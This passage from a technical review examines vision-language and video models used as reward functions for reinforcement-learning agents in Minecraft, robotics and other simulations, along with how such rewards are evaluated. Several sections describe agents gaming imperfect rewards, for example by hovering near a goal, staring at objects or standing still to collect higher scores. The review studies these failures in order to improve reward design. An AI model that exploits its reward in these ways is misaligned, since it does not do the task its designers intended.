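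They first tested models with 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters on recordings from Playhouse, measuring precision and recall. Precision is the share of rewards that the agent deserved, and recall is the share of real successes that earned a reward. A higher threshold usually raises precision but lowers recall. Larger models combined the two better, and agents trained with them earned more true reward on goals they had not practised. In this case, the test on recordings predicted which models would train better agents. The models also differed in the type of image encoder, so size may not explain the whole improvement.

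On the phone, describing the finished state worked better than giving a command. The sentences Rocamonde and colleagues used also describe a finished state and could serve as photo captions.

In all five sets of tasks, the true reward rose together with CLIP's reward but stayed systematically below it. Baumli and colleagues attribute this gap to the model's errors. Part of the gap may instead arise because they plot CLIP's reward on the training goals and the true reward on goals held back for evaluation. An agent that is worse at unfamiliar goals would produce a gap even with a perfect reward model.

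Baumli and colleagues report no reward hacking "within the training budget", meaning that the true reward never fell while CLIP's reward kept rising. The result shows that maximising a CLIP score need not ruin performance, at least for these tasks and this amount of training. It is more convincing than a test on recordings because the agents could search for false positive rewards.

However, their definition of reward hacking is narrow. An agent could learn to open some apps correctly and to trigger false rewards for others, and both averages would still rise. Detecting this would require checking whether episodes that earned a reward without achieving the goal became more common during training.

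The reward was also relatively hard to exploit because each episode ended at the first reward of 1. In the object-finding tasks, looking at the object from close up is nearly the whole goal, so the staring that caused trouble in Minecraft would do little harm.

Finally, five sets of tasks are a small sample. Even if each counts as an independent trial, the hacking rate could be as high as 45 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level, when none of the five shows hacking. Longer training or a more capable agent could also uncover errors that these agents never found. Rocamonde and colleagues list robustness against this kind of search as future work.

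### One score for the whole episode

A still image cannot show how a robot moved. Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *RoboCLIP*, therefore used S3D, a video model trained on the narrated instructional videos of HowTo100M, which contain people doing everyday activities but no robot arms. The agent acts for 128 steps, and the model receives 32 frames from the resulting video. The reward is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{before the last step} \\ \mathbf{z}^d \cdot \mathbf{z}^v & \text{at the last step} \end{cases}$$

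where $\mathbf{z}^v$ is the embedding of the episode's video and $\mathbf{z}^d$ is the embedding of the task description. The description can be a sentence or a video of someone doing the task. Because the agent receives the score only once, it gains nothing by prolonging a good view. The disadvantage is that it has to work out for itself which of its 128 actions raised the score.

Sontakke and colleagues tested RoboCLIP with sentences describing three simulated robot-arm tasks: closing a drawer, closing a door and pressing a button. Before any training on the true reward, RoboCLIP's agents earned more than twice as much of it as agents trained with two imitation-learning methods. Those methods were weak baselines here, because they usually need many demonstrations and each received only one. However, they had the advantage of rewards based on the simulator's exact data, while RoboCLIP's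 rewards used only video.

Demonstration videos made the approach work in a simulated kitchen that looked unlike the model's training videos. With one video of the robot doing each task, agents learned to move a kettle and to open a sliding cabinet and a hinged one. They also copied incidental features of the demonstrations. The agent trained to open the hinged cabinet twirled its wrist as the robot did in the video, missed the handle, and opened the door by pushing near the hinge. The score evidently reflected the style of the movement as well as its result.

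On harder tasks, such as pushing a coffee cup or opening a tap, agents sometimes approached the object but did not finish the task. The Minecraft agents that found a cow but stayed at a distance failed in a similar way, although the score here came from a different model and covered the entire episode. Further training on one demonstration that included the robot's actions improved performance on these harder tasks by about 200 percent.

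Sontakke and colleagues also tried ordinary CLIP, applied to the last image of each episode, and found that it gave no useful signal. They suggest that still images lack information about motion. Dang and Edelkamp addressed the same problem by giving CLIP two images, from before and after each action. This required fine-tuning the model on 100,000 samples per task from the environment. Their reward produced better agents than a CLIP model fine-tuned to match single images with goals. However, the model's prediction errors sometimes left agents performing much worse than those trained with the same reward computed from the simulator's data.

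RoboCLIP trained agents for a fixed number of steps and then used the true reward to choose the best version of each, which is an important qualification to its results. The researchers acknowledge that this would be impossible in a real setting without a true reward, where a person would have to monitor progress. Rocamonde and colleagues selected by CLIP reward, which is a stricter test because it doesn't require knowing the true reward.

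### Scores used only for pretraining

Adeniji, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning*, doubted that such scores were reliable enough to define a task. They plotted three models' scores over recordings of a robot completing tasks correctly, and found that the scores were very noisy and did not rise smoothly as the robot made progress. They concluded that an agent trained on such a score was unlikely to learn a stable solution.

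The scores were used to encourage varied behaviour before the real training began. The main model, R3M, was trained on first-person videos of people, paired with written descriptions. It takes the first image of an episode, the current image and a sentence, and scores how well the sentence explains the change between the images. Its contrastive training encourages the score to rise over the course of a video and to be higher for the right description than for a wrong one.

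During pretraining, a simulated robot arm practised in scenes with random objects and backgrounds. ChatGPT supplied many kinds of instruction, and each episode used one of them. The reward was

$$r = 0.9\, r_{\text{novelty}} + 0.1\, r_{\text{language}}$$

where the novelty reward is higher in situations whose outcome the agent cannot yet predict well. The two rewards may differ in scale, so the weights do not show exactly how much each one influenced the agent. Afterwards, Adeniji and colleagues dropped both and trained the agent on a hand-written reward for each task.

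Over three runs per task, the pretrained agents consistently learned better than agents that started from scratch. They did better than agents pretrained on novelty alone on some tasks and about equally well on others. A wrong score does limited damage in this design because the later reward can correct what the agent has learned.

A further experiment, on picking up a cup, makes it less clear that the agent benefited from the meaning of the instructions. Adeniji and colleagues replaced them with unrelated snippets of Shakespeare. Pretraining on Shakespeare worked about as well as pretraining on sensible instructions when there was no novelty reward, but much worse when there was one. Pretraining on varied scores may therefore have some value even when the scores are nearly meaningless, while relevant instructions help direct the search for novelty.

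### Contrastive rewards in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still train agents on plain CLIP scores, often as a baseline for newer methods. Besides its Minecraft experiments, *VLM-AR3L* tested CLIP's cosine similarity as a reward on six other tasks, with three runs each. Agents trained on hand-written rewards solved all six in every run.

| Task | Success with the CLIP reward |
|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
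| Straighten Rope | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| Soccer | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| Sweep Into | 0.67 ± 0.47 |
| Drawer Open | 0.33 ± 0.47 |
| Pass Water | 0.00 ± 0.00 |

The Sweep Into result matches two successful runs and one complete failure, and the Drawer Open result matches one success and two failures. On these tasks, the reward seems to have worked fully or not at all, depending on the run. The figures use the best saved version of the agent from each run, so they show whether an agent ever solved the task, not whether it would have kept solving it with more training.

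In *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning*, Koussios, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to correct the score during training without giving the model the true reward, using facts about each task that a person can state in advance. For example, a pole leaning 15 degrees to the left is as far from upright as one leaning 15 degrees to the right, so CLIP should give an image and its mirror image the same score. Their method adjusts a small set of added weights to make such scores agree while keeping the scores for clearly different images apart. For some tasks, it instead adjusts the weights to make the score change in proportion to the state of the environment.

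Their CartPole agents failed to learn with an unmodified CLIP model of 86 million parameters but succeeded with this adjustment. Rocamonde et al. and *VLM-AR3L* had both solved CartPole with unmodified CLIP models, so results depend on the set-up even for this simple task.

For most of the experiments, Koussios and colleagues first trained CLIP to predict the true reward from images, until agents could partly solve each task. They did this because unmodified models often failed completely. Their main results therefore concern improvements to a score that already partly works. The table gives the EPIC distances and, in brackets, the correlations calculated with the formula above.

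| Task | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.43 (0.63) | 0.28 (0.85) |
| MountainCar | 0.31 (0.81) | 0.23 (0.89) |
| Moving a robot arm to a target | 0.34 (0.76) | 0.31 (0.80) |
| Turning a cube in a robot hand | 0.30 (0.82) | 0.26 (0.86) |

Agents also learned faster with the adjusted scores, although the extra computation roughly doubled the training time. The distances have the same weakness as those for kneeling, because none of the images for the first three tasks came from an agent trying to maximise CLIP's score. Half came from random behaviour and half from an agent trained on the true reward. The CartPole row is also hard to interpret, because its listed true reward penalises only how fast the pole turns, which a single image cannot show.

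Other projects use the contrastive score as one part of a larger reward. In *DriveVLM-RL*, Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated car with a CLIP score that compares an overhead view with "The road is clear with no car accidents" and with a description of a collision. When a pedestrian, a cyclist or an animal appears, a generative model describes the danger, and CLIP also compares this description with the camera image. The combined score sets the car's target speed. The rest of the reward depends on lane position, heading and stability, with a penalty for crashes. The average collision speed was 1.75 km/h, compared with 10.09 km/h for the strongest competing method based on vision-language models. Because the reward has so many components, this result does not show how well the contrastive score would work alone.

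The same kind of reward is also used to train language models. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a language model that learned to write code for drawings. A renderer turns the code into an image, and a contrastive model such as CLIP compares the image with the requested caption. The reward is the cosine similarity, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The program produces one finished picture, so there is no sequence of views to linger on, and a picture that matches its caption is close to what the user wanted.

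### What the successful tasks have in common

The clearest successes have goals that a single picture can show, such as a robot kneeling or a phone displaying the calculator. For these goals, matching the sentence is almost the same as completing the task, so a score that measures only the match can be good enough. "Milk a cow" is different because the picture looks much the same before and after. This may be why an ordinary CLIP model could teach kneeling while MineCLIP, despite its training on Minecraft, often struggled to teach hunting. Ordinary CLIP also failed when the end state was subtle, as with crossed arms.

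Familiar images also helped. Rocamonde and colleagues nearly tripled the success rate for kneeling by changing only the graphics and the camera. This fits Fan and colleagues' suspicion that Minecraft's creatures look too unrealistic for the original CLIP. One way around the problem is to compare the agent's video with a demonstration recorded in the same environment, as in RoboCLIP's kitchen tasks. The two videos look alike even if neither resembles the model's training data.

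The tasks were also short. The humanoid's episodes lasted 100 steps and RoboCLIP's 128, compared with up to 14,400 for building a house in the BASALT competition. None of these experiments varied task length alone, so they do not show how quickly the approach would break down on longer tasks. Rocamonde and colleagues expect misspecification to become more likely as tasks grow too complex to describe in one sentence, and they recommend monitoring the trained agents independently.

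Training can fail even on short tasks with a visible end state, such as opening a drawer. In two of the three *VLM-AR3L* runs, the agent apparently never learned to do this.

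## Comparisons with other ways of learning from video

MineCLIP learns which clips go with which words. Nothing in its training requires the end of a milking video to score higher than the beginning. Video also contains other information, such as the order of the frames, which frames usually follow which, and indirectly which keys a player pressed. Several newer rewards use this information. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls a plain CLIP score a "semantic prior" rather than a calibrated measure of progress. Most of the methods below come from robotics, so they are only indirect evidence of what would work in Minecraft.

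### Adding frame order to a contrastive model

The smallest change is to keep the contrastive loss and add a penalty. Alakuijala, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Video-Language Critic*, train a model that scores a robot video up to each frame. Whenever the score falls from one frame to the next in a successful video, training adds the size of the fall to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{contrastive}} + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t}\max\big(0,\; S(v^i_{1:t}, c^i) - S(v^i_{1:t+1}, c^i)\big)$$

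Here $S$ is the score, $v^i_{1:t}$ is the $i$-th video up to frame $t$, $c^i$ is its caption, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the penalty. If four successive frames score 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7, the score falls only once, from 0.5 to 0.4, so the penalty is 0.1 before weighting.

The model by Alakuijala and colleagues also drops cosine similarity and instead computes a score directly from the sentence and frames together. MineCLIP has to condense a clip into an embedding without knowing the goal, and they found that such embeddings lose too much information about task completion. They train their model on failed attempts as well, which count as wrong matches for every caption. This makes the model less likely to give a high score merely because the right objects are present.

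However, the penalty does not force the score to rise. A score that jumps when the sheep appears and then stays level incurs no penalty, but it gives an agent no reason to approach the sheep. The penalty also applies when the score falls because a demonstrator really has undone some progress, for instance by putting an object down to get a better grip.

### ReWiND's progress objective

Other models learn to predict progress itself. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, train one as follows:

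1. Take a successful video of $T$ frames and its instruction. The target for frame $t$ is $t/T$, so it rises evenly to 1.
2. Pair the same instruction with a video of something else. The target is now 0 for every frame.
3. Cut a successful video at a random frame and play the last few frames backwards. The targets now count down.
4. Adjust the model to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and the targets.

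Without the rewound videos, the loss for one instruction $z$ is

$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(R(o_{1:t}, z) - \frac{t}{T}\right)^2 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(o^{\text{other}}_{1:t}, z)^2$$

where $R$ is the predicted progress, $o_{1:t}$ is the matching video up to frame $t$, and $o^{\text{other}}$ is the unrelated one. Suppose a ten-frame video shows a robot picking up a cup, and step 3 cuts it at frame 6 and rewinds three frames. The targets are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, followed by 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The result looks like a robot that grasps the cup and drops it, so the model sees something like a failure without anyone having to record one.

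This objective addresses the main weakness of the contrastive score. If a video shows a robot reaching for a cup and lifting it, the cup is visible throughout, but the progress targets differ over time, so the model has to learn what changes. However, the objective requires videos that each show one task from start to finish, and narrated Minecraft footage rarely does. The targets also increase at a constant rate, even when the demonstrator pauses and makes no progress.

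ReWiND's reward scheme shares a problem with MineCLIP's. The agent receives the predicted progress as reward at every step, and the episode ends at success, so the agent can earn more reward by staying just short of the goal than by finishing. In the real-robot experiments, a human supervisor detected success. Zhang, Luo and colleagues considered using a threshold on the model's output instead, but that output's range varied too much between unfamiliar tasks.

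### Rewarding the change between frames

Liu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *TimeRewarder*, avoid the incentive to hover by paying only for change, as DELTA does. Their model sees two frames, $u$ and $v$, from the same successful video of $T$ frames and learns to predict their signed distance in time:

$$d_{uv} = \frac{v-u}{T-1}$$

In a video of 101 frames, the distance from frame 20 to frame 30 is 0.1, and the distance from frame 30 to frame 20 is −0.1. During reinforcement learning, the reward is the predicted distance from the agent's previous frame to its current one. Training mostly uses pairs of frames that are close together, because the agent's rewards depend on small changes.

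The model does not take instructions as input. Liu and colleagues trained a separate one for each of ten tasks in Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, using 100 successful videos per task. On nine of the tasks, agents trained with the model's reward learned faster and reached a higher success rate than agents trained with any competing reward, including the simulator's hand-written dense reward. All of these agents also received a reward for success, and without it none completed a task within the 200,000 steps of training. The learned reward supplemented the success check, as MineCLIP's did on the Programmatic tasks.

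Back-and-forth motion also causes errors when a model predicts the number of steps remaining from a single frame. A robot hand may look the same when it reaches for a drawer and when it withdraws after putting something inside. If the first moment is four steps from the end and the second is one step from the end, the model will predict the average, 2.5, for both. Liu and colleagues suggest giving the model a short history of frames instead.

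### A clock can pass for a progress score

Researchers often test progress models by checking whether the score rises during a successful recording. But a clock that outputs $t/T$ regardless of the video passes this test perfectly, and it would be useless as a reward because every behaviour would receive the same reward at the same step. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection. It also compares 27 models and finds that scores given during a task follow the course of the attempt more closely than the actual state of the task.

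ReWiND's transformer needs the order of the frames to distinguish pulling from pushing. The usual solution is to attach a position code to each frame, but the model can then predict progress from the code instead of from the images. When Zhang, Luo and colleagues attached a code to every frame, the scores followed time more closely in unfamiliar demonstrations but were worse at ranking failed, nearly successful and successful attempts. They therefore attach a code only to the first frame.

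The images themselves can also show how much time has passed. In Minecraft, the sun moves across the sky, so a model trained on long recordings could learn to predict progress partly from the time of day. Rewinding the videos would not remove this cue, because the sun would move backwards too.

### The likelihood of the next frame

A video prediction model learns which frame is likely to come next. Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023), in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, train such a model on expert videos and reward an agent for producing frames that it finds likely. Their method, VIPER, uses

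$$r_t = \ln p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t}) + \beta\, r_t^{\text{explore}}$$

where $p$ is the model's probability for the next frame given the earlier ones, and the second term rewards the agent for exploring. In practice, the model sees only a short window of earlier frames.

This reward depends on motion, which MineCLIP struggles to capture. Two videos with the same frames in a different order can have very different probabilities. The reward also needs no captions, so it isn't affected when players talk about one thing while doing another. Escontrela and colleagues tested it on 28 tasks, including simulated robots and Atari games, without giving the agents the true reward. On one set of 15 tasks, the agents came close to expert performance. The comparison method, Adversarial Motion Priors, also learns from expert videos, but it trains a network to tell the agent's behaviour from the expert's.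 The experiments do not include a CLIP-style reward.

A video can be likely under a prediction model without showing good behavior. Escontrela and colleagues give the example of a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. The single most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, although it would practically never occur. Similarly, a motionless scene is easy to predict. If the model gives the next frame a probability of 0.9 when the robot stands still and 0.3 when it moves correctly, the rewards (the logarithms of these probabilities) are about −0.1 and −1.2, so standing still gets a higher reward. In the robot-arm tasks, the model gave high probabilities to stationary robots, and the trained agents rarely moved. Using only every fourth frame helped, because more changed between frames.

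The model also learns details unrelated to skill. In the expert Pong videos, the opponent never scores. After the opponent scored against an agent in training, the scoreboard no longer matched the expert videos, and the agent tended to behave erratically. Hiding the scoreboard made training more stable.

VIPER's need for expert videos is a larger obstacle. For the Atari games and most of the simulated robots, Escontrela and colleagues obtained the videos by training agents on the true reward and keeping their best episodes. This is fine for testing the method but would not work for a task that has no true reward. YouTube has plenty of videos of people building haunted houses in Minecraft, but they are far more varied than the videos in these experiments.

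### Comparisons made by a generative model

A generative vision-language model can judge pictures in words. *RL-VLM-F* (2024) shows such a model two images from an agent's training along with the goal, and first asks it to describe how well each image achieves the goal. It then asks the model to choose the better image, based on that description. A small network learns a reward $r$ from these choices, typically by treating the probability that image $B$ beats image $A$ as

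$$P(B \text{ beats } A) = \frac{e^{r(B)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

If the network gives two images rewards of 0.2 and 1.2, it predicts a 0.73 probability that the generative model will choose the second. Training adjusts the rewards until these predictions match the generative model's choices.

The formula in *RL-VLM-F* looks like the contrastive loss, but it compares two images under the same goal, so a pair can show an agent standing beside a sheep and an agent that has just sheared one. The images come from the agent's own behaviour, and the method keeps adding new ones during training. MineCLIP, by contrast, stays fixed while the agent's behaviour drifts away from human play.

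The small network can only be as reliable as the choices it learns from. Each choice compares two still images, which may not show what happened before, and shows only which is better, not by how much. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) has the generative model give absolute ratings instead and reports that this makes better use of its feedback.

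Generative models are also slow. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one to judge robot images. It took about 0.36 seconds to estimate progress and about 7 seconds to compare two images and write an explanation. They therefore queried it only once every ten steps and reused each reward until the next query. *RL-VLM-F* avoids most of this delay because the generative model only labels pairs, while the small network computes the reward at each step.

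### Learning from failures

Videos of successful attempts contain little information about what failure looks like, and failed attempts have no obvious progress labels. If a robot picks up a marker, drops it and tries again, it is unclear how far along it is at each moment. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing whole attempts. A failed attempt can be ranked below a successful one even if nobody can say whether it reached 40 or 60 percent.

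Robometer is a generative vision-language model with added outputs for progress, success and preference. Its training data contain more than a million recordings, from 21 kinds of robot as well as from people, and include many failures. The preference output learns from three kinds of pairs:

- a successful and a failed attempt at the same task, or two attempts with different amounts of known progress
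- a video of the requested task and a video of another task
- a successful video played forwards and one with a rewound section

The model takes eight frames from each video, so it cannot use length as a sign of quality. The total loss is the sum of the preference, progress and success losses. The preference output is used only for comparisons. During reinforcement learning, the agent receives the predicted progress as its reward, and the success output determines when an episode ends.

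On two simulated tasks, agents learned faster with a version of the reward model trained on failures and preferences than with versions trained only on successful videos. A version trained only to predict progress gave scores that rose almost perfectly with time, but it was much worse at ranking failed attempts below successful ones.

In a test on a real robot arm, practice with Robometer's reward raised success on one task from 20 to 85 percent, while practice with the reward from RoboReward, another generative reward model, reached 55 percent. RoboReward often gave the top score when the robot handled the wrong object. Each rate comes from 20 trials (17 and 11 successes), so the size of Robometer's advantage is uncertain.

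Wu and colleagues found much smaller gains in their own comparison. They started with a simulated robot that succeeded in 55.6 percent of attempts and continued its training with different progress rewards.

| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No further training | 55.6 ± 3.3 |
| TOPReward | 51.1 ± 1.6 |
| RoboReward | 53.4 ± 1.9 |
| Robometer | 57.4 ± 1.2 |
| *Large Reward Models* | 58.9 ± 2.2 |
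| Simulator's own reward | 60.7 ± 1.9 |

TOPReward uses as its reward the probability that an unmodified generative model assigns to "true" when asked whether the task is complete. Even the simulator's reward added only five points, so there was little room for any learned reward to help. Two of the learned rewards left the robot performing worse on average than no further training did. The spreads cover repeated tests of a single trained robot, not repeated training, so the small differences may not appear in another training run.

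### Head-to-head results with contrastive rewards

Few training experiments compare these rewards with a contrastive one. Alakuijala and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, on six Meta-World tasks that their model had not seen. They first fine-tuned each competing model on the same 40 other tasks, a fairer test than using them unchanged. The table shows average success rates in percent, measured at the point in training when an agent with the hand-written reward would have mastered the task.

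| Reward | Training method | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Video-Language Critic | Contrastive, with frame order | 72 ± 11 |
| LOReL | Classification | 59 ± 9 |
| RoboCLIP | Contrastive, on video | 50 ± 12 |
| Success only | None | 41 ± 8 |
| LIV | Contrastive, on images | 39 ± 11 |
| Voltron | Reconstruction | 29 ± 9 |
| R3M | Contrastive, on images | 16 ± 10 |

LIV is the closest to CLIP, and on average it did no better than the success reward alone. However, its average is given as 39, while its separate results for easy and hard tasks give an average of 52, so one of the figures must be wrong. Video-Language Critic averaged 22 points more than RoboCLIP, but both averages are imprecise, and it learned faster than every earlier method on only three of the six tasks. The models also differ in architecture, so the table does not isolate the effect of frame order.

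Video-Language Critic raised the average success rate on 25 Meta-World tasks from 58 to 78 percent after training on Meta-World itself, but only to 63 percent after training on 698,000 recordings of real robots, mostly different from the one in Meta-World.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues tested ReWiND on eight unfamiliar Meta-World tasks. Its agents reached a typical success rate of 79 percent after 100,000 steps, about twice that of agents trained with Video-Language Critic. Agents trained with a fine-tuned LIV did worse than both. The baselines were at a disadvantage because they learned from only 100 demonstrations, while ReWiND also used about 356,000 recordings of other robots. For their own test, Video-Language Critic's designers trained it on nearly 3,000 Meta-World videos, including failures.

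The clearest comparison in Minecraft is the *VLM-AR3L* experiment described earlier, where rewards based on Gemini's image comparisons did far better than MineCLIP's raw score. None of these three experiments compares a newer reward with MineCLIP's full DIRECT set-up.

### Imitating the players

Gameplay video can also teach an agent without any reward. The difficulty is that a YouTube video shows what happened on the screen but not which keys the player pressed. In *Video PreTraining*, a 2022 paper from OpenAI, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues solved this for Minecraft in three steps:

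1. They paid people to play while software recorded their keyboard and mouse, which gave them about 2,000 hours of labelled play.
2. They trained a model to infer each action from the frames before and after it. This is easier than deciding what to do, because the model can see the result. If the inventory opens in the next frame, for example, the player must have pressed the inventory key.
3. They used this model to label 70,000 hours of online video, then trained an agent to predict the player's next action from past frames alone.

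The last step is called behavioural cloning. Jiang and colleagues contrast this approach with MineCLIP, which needs no recorded actions. The cloned policy has no score to exploit, so it would learn to stare at a cow only if players did. But it copies players' detours and mistakes, and it does not take instructions. To get the policy to make a diamond pickaxe, Baker and colleagues trained it further with reinforcement learning, using a hand-written reward for collecting the necessary items. It then made the pickaxe in 2.5 percent of ten-minute episodes.

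STEVE-1, which Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds instructions to the cloned agent by using MineCLIP embeddings as goals instead of as rewards. During training, the agent starts from a moment in recorded play and receives MineCLIP's embedding of the 16 frames leading up to a later moment. It learns to reproduce the actions in between, which show one way of reaching that goal. A second network converts the embedding of a written instruction into a video embedding for the agent to follow. The agent reliably completed 12 of 13 early-game tasks.

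STEVE-1 may still do the wrong thing if MineCLIP's embeddings for milking a cow and standing beside one are nearly the same. But the agent does not search for behaviour that raises MineCLIP's score, so training cannot teach it to exploit small errors in the score. The drawback is that it can learn only from what the recordings contain.

### Game-playing agents since 2025

Recent agents still rely heavily on imitation. NitroGen, which researchers at NVIDIA and elsewhere released in December 2025, learned from 40,000 hours of video covering more than 1,000 games. Its developers used videos that show the player's controller inputs on screen, so they did not have to infer the actions from the gameplay.

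SIMA 2, an agent that Google DeepMind announced in November 2025, combines imitation with a learned reward. It is built on the generative model Gemini and first learned from recordings of people playing three-dimensional games, with descriptions written partly by people and partly by Gemini. It can then practise without further human demonstrations. Gemini proposes a task and estimates a reward for the agent's attempt, and later versions of the agent train on this experience. A generative model therefore supplies the reward, as MineCLIP did in Fan and colleagues' work, but only after the agent has learned to play by imitation.

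## Tests on fixed recordings

Researchers can test a video-language model as a reward function by collecting recordings, asking people which ones show the task completed, and comparing their labels with the model's scores. This takes far fewer resources than training an agent with the reward. Researchers can also score the same recordings with several models and include awkward cases that an agent would rarely produce.

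A high score for a failed attempt proves that the reward is misspecified, but finding no such scores is much weaker evidence that the reward is sound, because no agent has searched for behaviour that scores well. Suppose one failed episode in 200 scores as high as a success. A test with 100 failed episodes would miss the problem 61 percent of the time, since $0.995^{100} \approx 0.61$. An agent that fails 10,000 times during training would produce about 50 such episodes, each of which would make the behaviour more likely to recur.

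### MineCLIP and human judges

The close agreement with human labels that Fan and colleagues reported for their four Creative tasks comes from a test of this kind, with 100 successes and 100 failures per task. The results are F1 scores, which combine precision $P$ (the share of episodes classified as successes that really were) with recall $R$ (the share of real successes that the model found):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

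For example, on a set of 100 successes and 100 failures, a model that accepts 90 of the successes and 30 of the failures has a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.9, which gives an F1 score of 82 percent. A model that always answers "success" has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 score is 66.7 percent even though it does not distinguish successes from failures.

| Model | Find Nether Portal | Find Ocean | Dig Hole | Lay Carpet |
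|---|---|---|---|---|
| MineCLIP, attention | 98.7 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 97.4 |
| MineCLIP, averaging | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.4 |
| Original CLIP | 48.7 | 98.4 | 80.6 | 54.1 |

MineCLIP's results correspond to at most about five mistakes in 200 episodes. (No set of 200 judgements gives a score of exactly 98.7, so the calculation must have differed slightly from the description.) The original CLIP did nearly as well on oceans, but on portals and carpets it scored lower than a model that always answers "success".

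CLIP could have received those two low scores without guessing. A coin toss would give an F1 score of about 50, but so would a very cautious model that accepted 32 of the successes and none of the failures. That model would classify 66 percent of the episodes correctly. Telling the two apart would require the precision and recall.

Fan and colleagues set MineCLIP's threshold for success by clustering its scores on the same 200 episodes. They did not use the labels, so they did not tune the threshold to match them. However, their clustering method works best when the scores fall into two clearly separate groups, which tends to happen when half of the episodes are clear successes and half are clear failures.

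### How hard were the failures?

A failed attempt to find an ocean could be an episode in a desert or one in which the agent glimpses the sea and turns back. Any model that recognises water can reject the desert episode. Fan and colleagues do not explain how the judges chose the failures, though the results partly suggest how.

The original CLIP scored 98.4 on oceans without training on Minecraft. Fan and colleagues think this is because the game's oceans have a similar texture to real ones. If so, recognising water was enough to classify nearly every episode, and few of the failed episodes can have been near misses.

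The averaging version of MineCLIP ignores the order of the 16 frames in a clip, yet it made no mistakes on "dig a hole" and was at least as good as the attention version on every task, so the test required little or no information about frame order within a clip. An agent that dug a hole and immediately filled it in would have been a harder case. Agents trained with the averaging version as their reward also failed to learn any of the four animal tasks, so excellent agreement on recordings of some tasks did not make it a good reward for others.

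Classifying episodes by their average score also hides when the score was high. An agent that searches for a long time and then goes through a portal could have a lower average than one that stands in front of a portal throughout. The most informative failures would come from agents trained to maximise MineCLIP's score, because those failures would include any ways the agents had found to get high scores without completing the task.

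Fan and colleagues also tried five more complex tasks. For each task, people labelled 50 segments of YouTube video, which MineCLIP scored against a set of negative examples.

| Task | MineCLIP, attention | MineCLIP, averaging | Original CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ride a minecart | 95.9 | 96.9 | 70.0 |
| Build a fence | 91.4 | 83.1 | 24.5 |
| Build a swimming pool | 85.0 | 94.7 | 71.7 |
| Build a farm | 78.7 | 73.4 | 62.5 |
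| Build a house | 63.7 | 37.4 | 52.9 |

MineCLIP did worst on houses, the kind of task that most needs a learned reward. Fan and colleagues do not state how many negative examples they used, but if there were as many negatives as positives, always answering "success" would have beaten both versions of MineCLIP on this task. The videos showed people playing, as MineCLIP's training clips do, so unfamiliar agent behaviour cannot explain the result. Houses vary more than minecarts, and a clip of someone placing blocks could show the construction of almost any building.

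### Altered recordings and instructions

One way to get harder cases is to change a recording or its instruction so that they no longer match. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) did this in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* with CLIP-style models they had fine-tuned on expert play in three environments: Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft; the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge; and a task in Minigrid's simple rooms where the agent must touch objects in a given order. The table illustrates the changes with instructions from Montezuma's Revenge.

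| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Play the recording backwards | The instruction is "climb down the middle ladder", but the player now climbs up |
| Negate the instruction | The player climbs down, but the instruction is not to |
| Swap two steps | The instruction is to climb a ladder and then grab a key, but the recording shows the key first |
| Cut off a step | The instruction asks for both, but the recording ends after the ladder |

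The models still gave high scores to the altered pairs in all three environments, although all of these changes should lower the score considerably. Huang and colleagues show this in charts without listing the values, so it is hard to compare the size of the problem between changes.

The score a good model should give also depends on the change. A recording that shows one of two steps partly matches its instruction, so a score halfway between a match and a mismatch would be reasonable. That score would still cause trouble as a reward. If the task is to pick up a tool and then fix a machine, the agent gets rewarded for picking up the tool and may never learn to do the repair. Doing the steps in the wrong order can be worse than leaving the task unfinished. Huang and colleagues give the example of machinery that should be turned off before maintenance.

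The rewards are insensitive to order partly because of their design. One of the two reward models in the study receives only the latest frame, so it can detect a swap only if that frame reveals it. The other compares a longer stretch of behaviour with the instruction, but compresses each into an embedding. Huang and colleagues write that such compact embeddings are largely insensitive to order.

The models had even trained on similar altered pairs as examples of mismatches. They also did well on ordinary test data. In Crafter, both rewards reached a precision of about 0.98, yet agents trained with them did worse than agents trained without them. For one of these models, the reported precision and recall should give an F1 score of 0.98, but the table lists 0.85. Different ways of averaging might explain this. Even if the precision is right, it applies only to recordings of expert play, and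 an agent in training mostly does things that no expert would do.

### Word order, negation and written text

Tests on photographs have found similar weaknesses in CLIP itself. In 2022, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested whether CLIP-style models can distinguish captions such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". CLIP did only a little better than guessing. The researchers attributed this to contrastive training, which seldom requires attention to word order. Performance improved when they added captions with the same words in a different order to the training data.

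Negation was still a problem in 2025, when Alhamoud and colleagues published a large benchmark of negated captions for images and videos. CLIP-style models often performed no better than chance. Fine-tuning on millions of synthetic captions with negation helped but did not solve the problem. This matters when instructions include prohibitions. The house-building instructions in the BASALT competition, for example, list things not to do to the village, and a model that ignores the "not" would give a higher score for harming the villagers.

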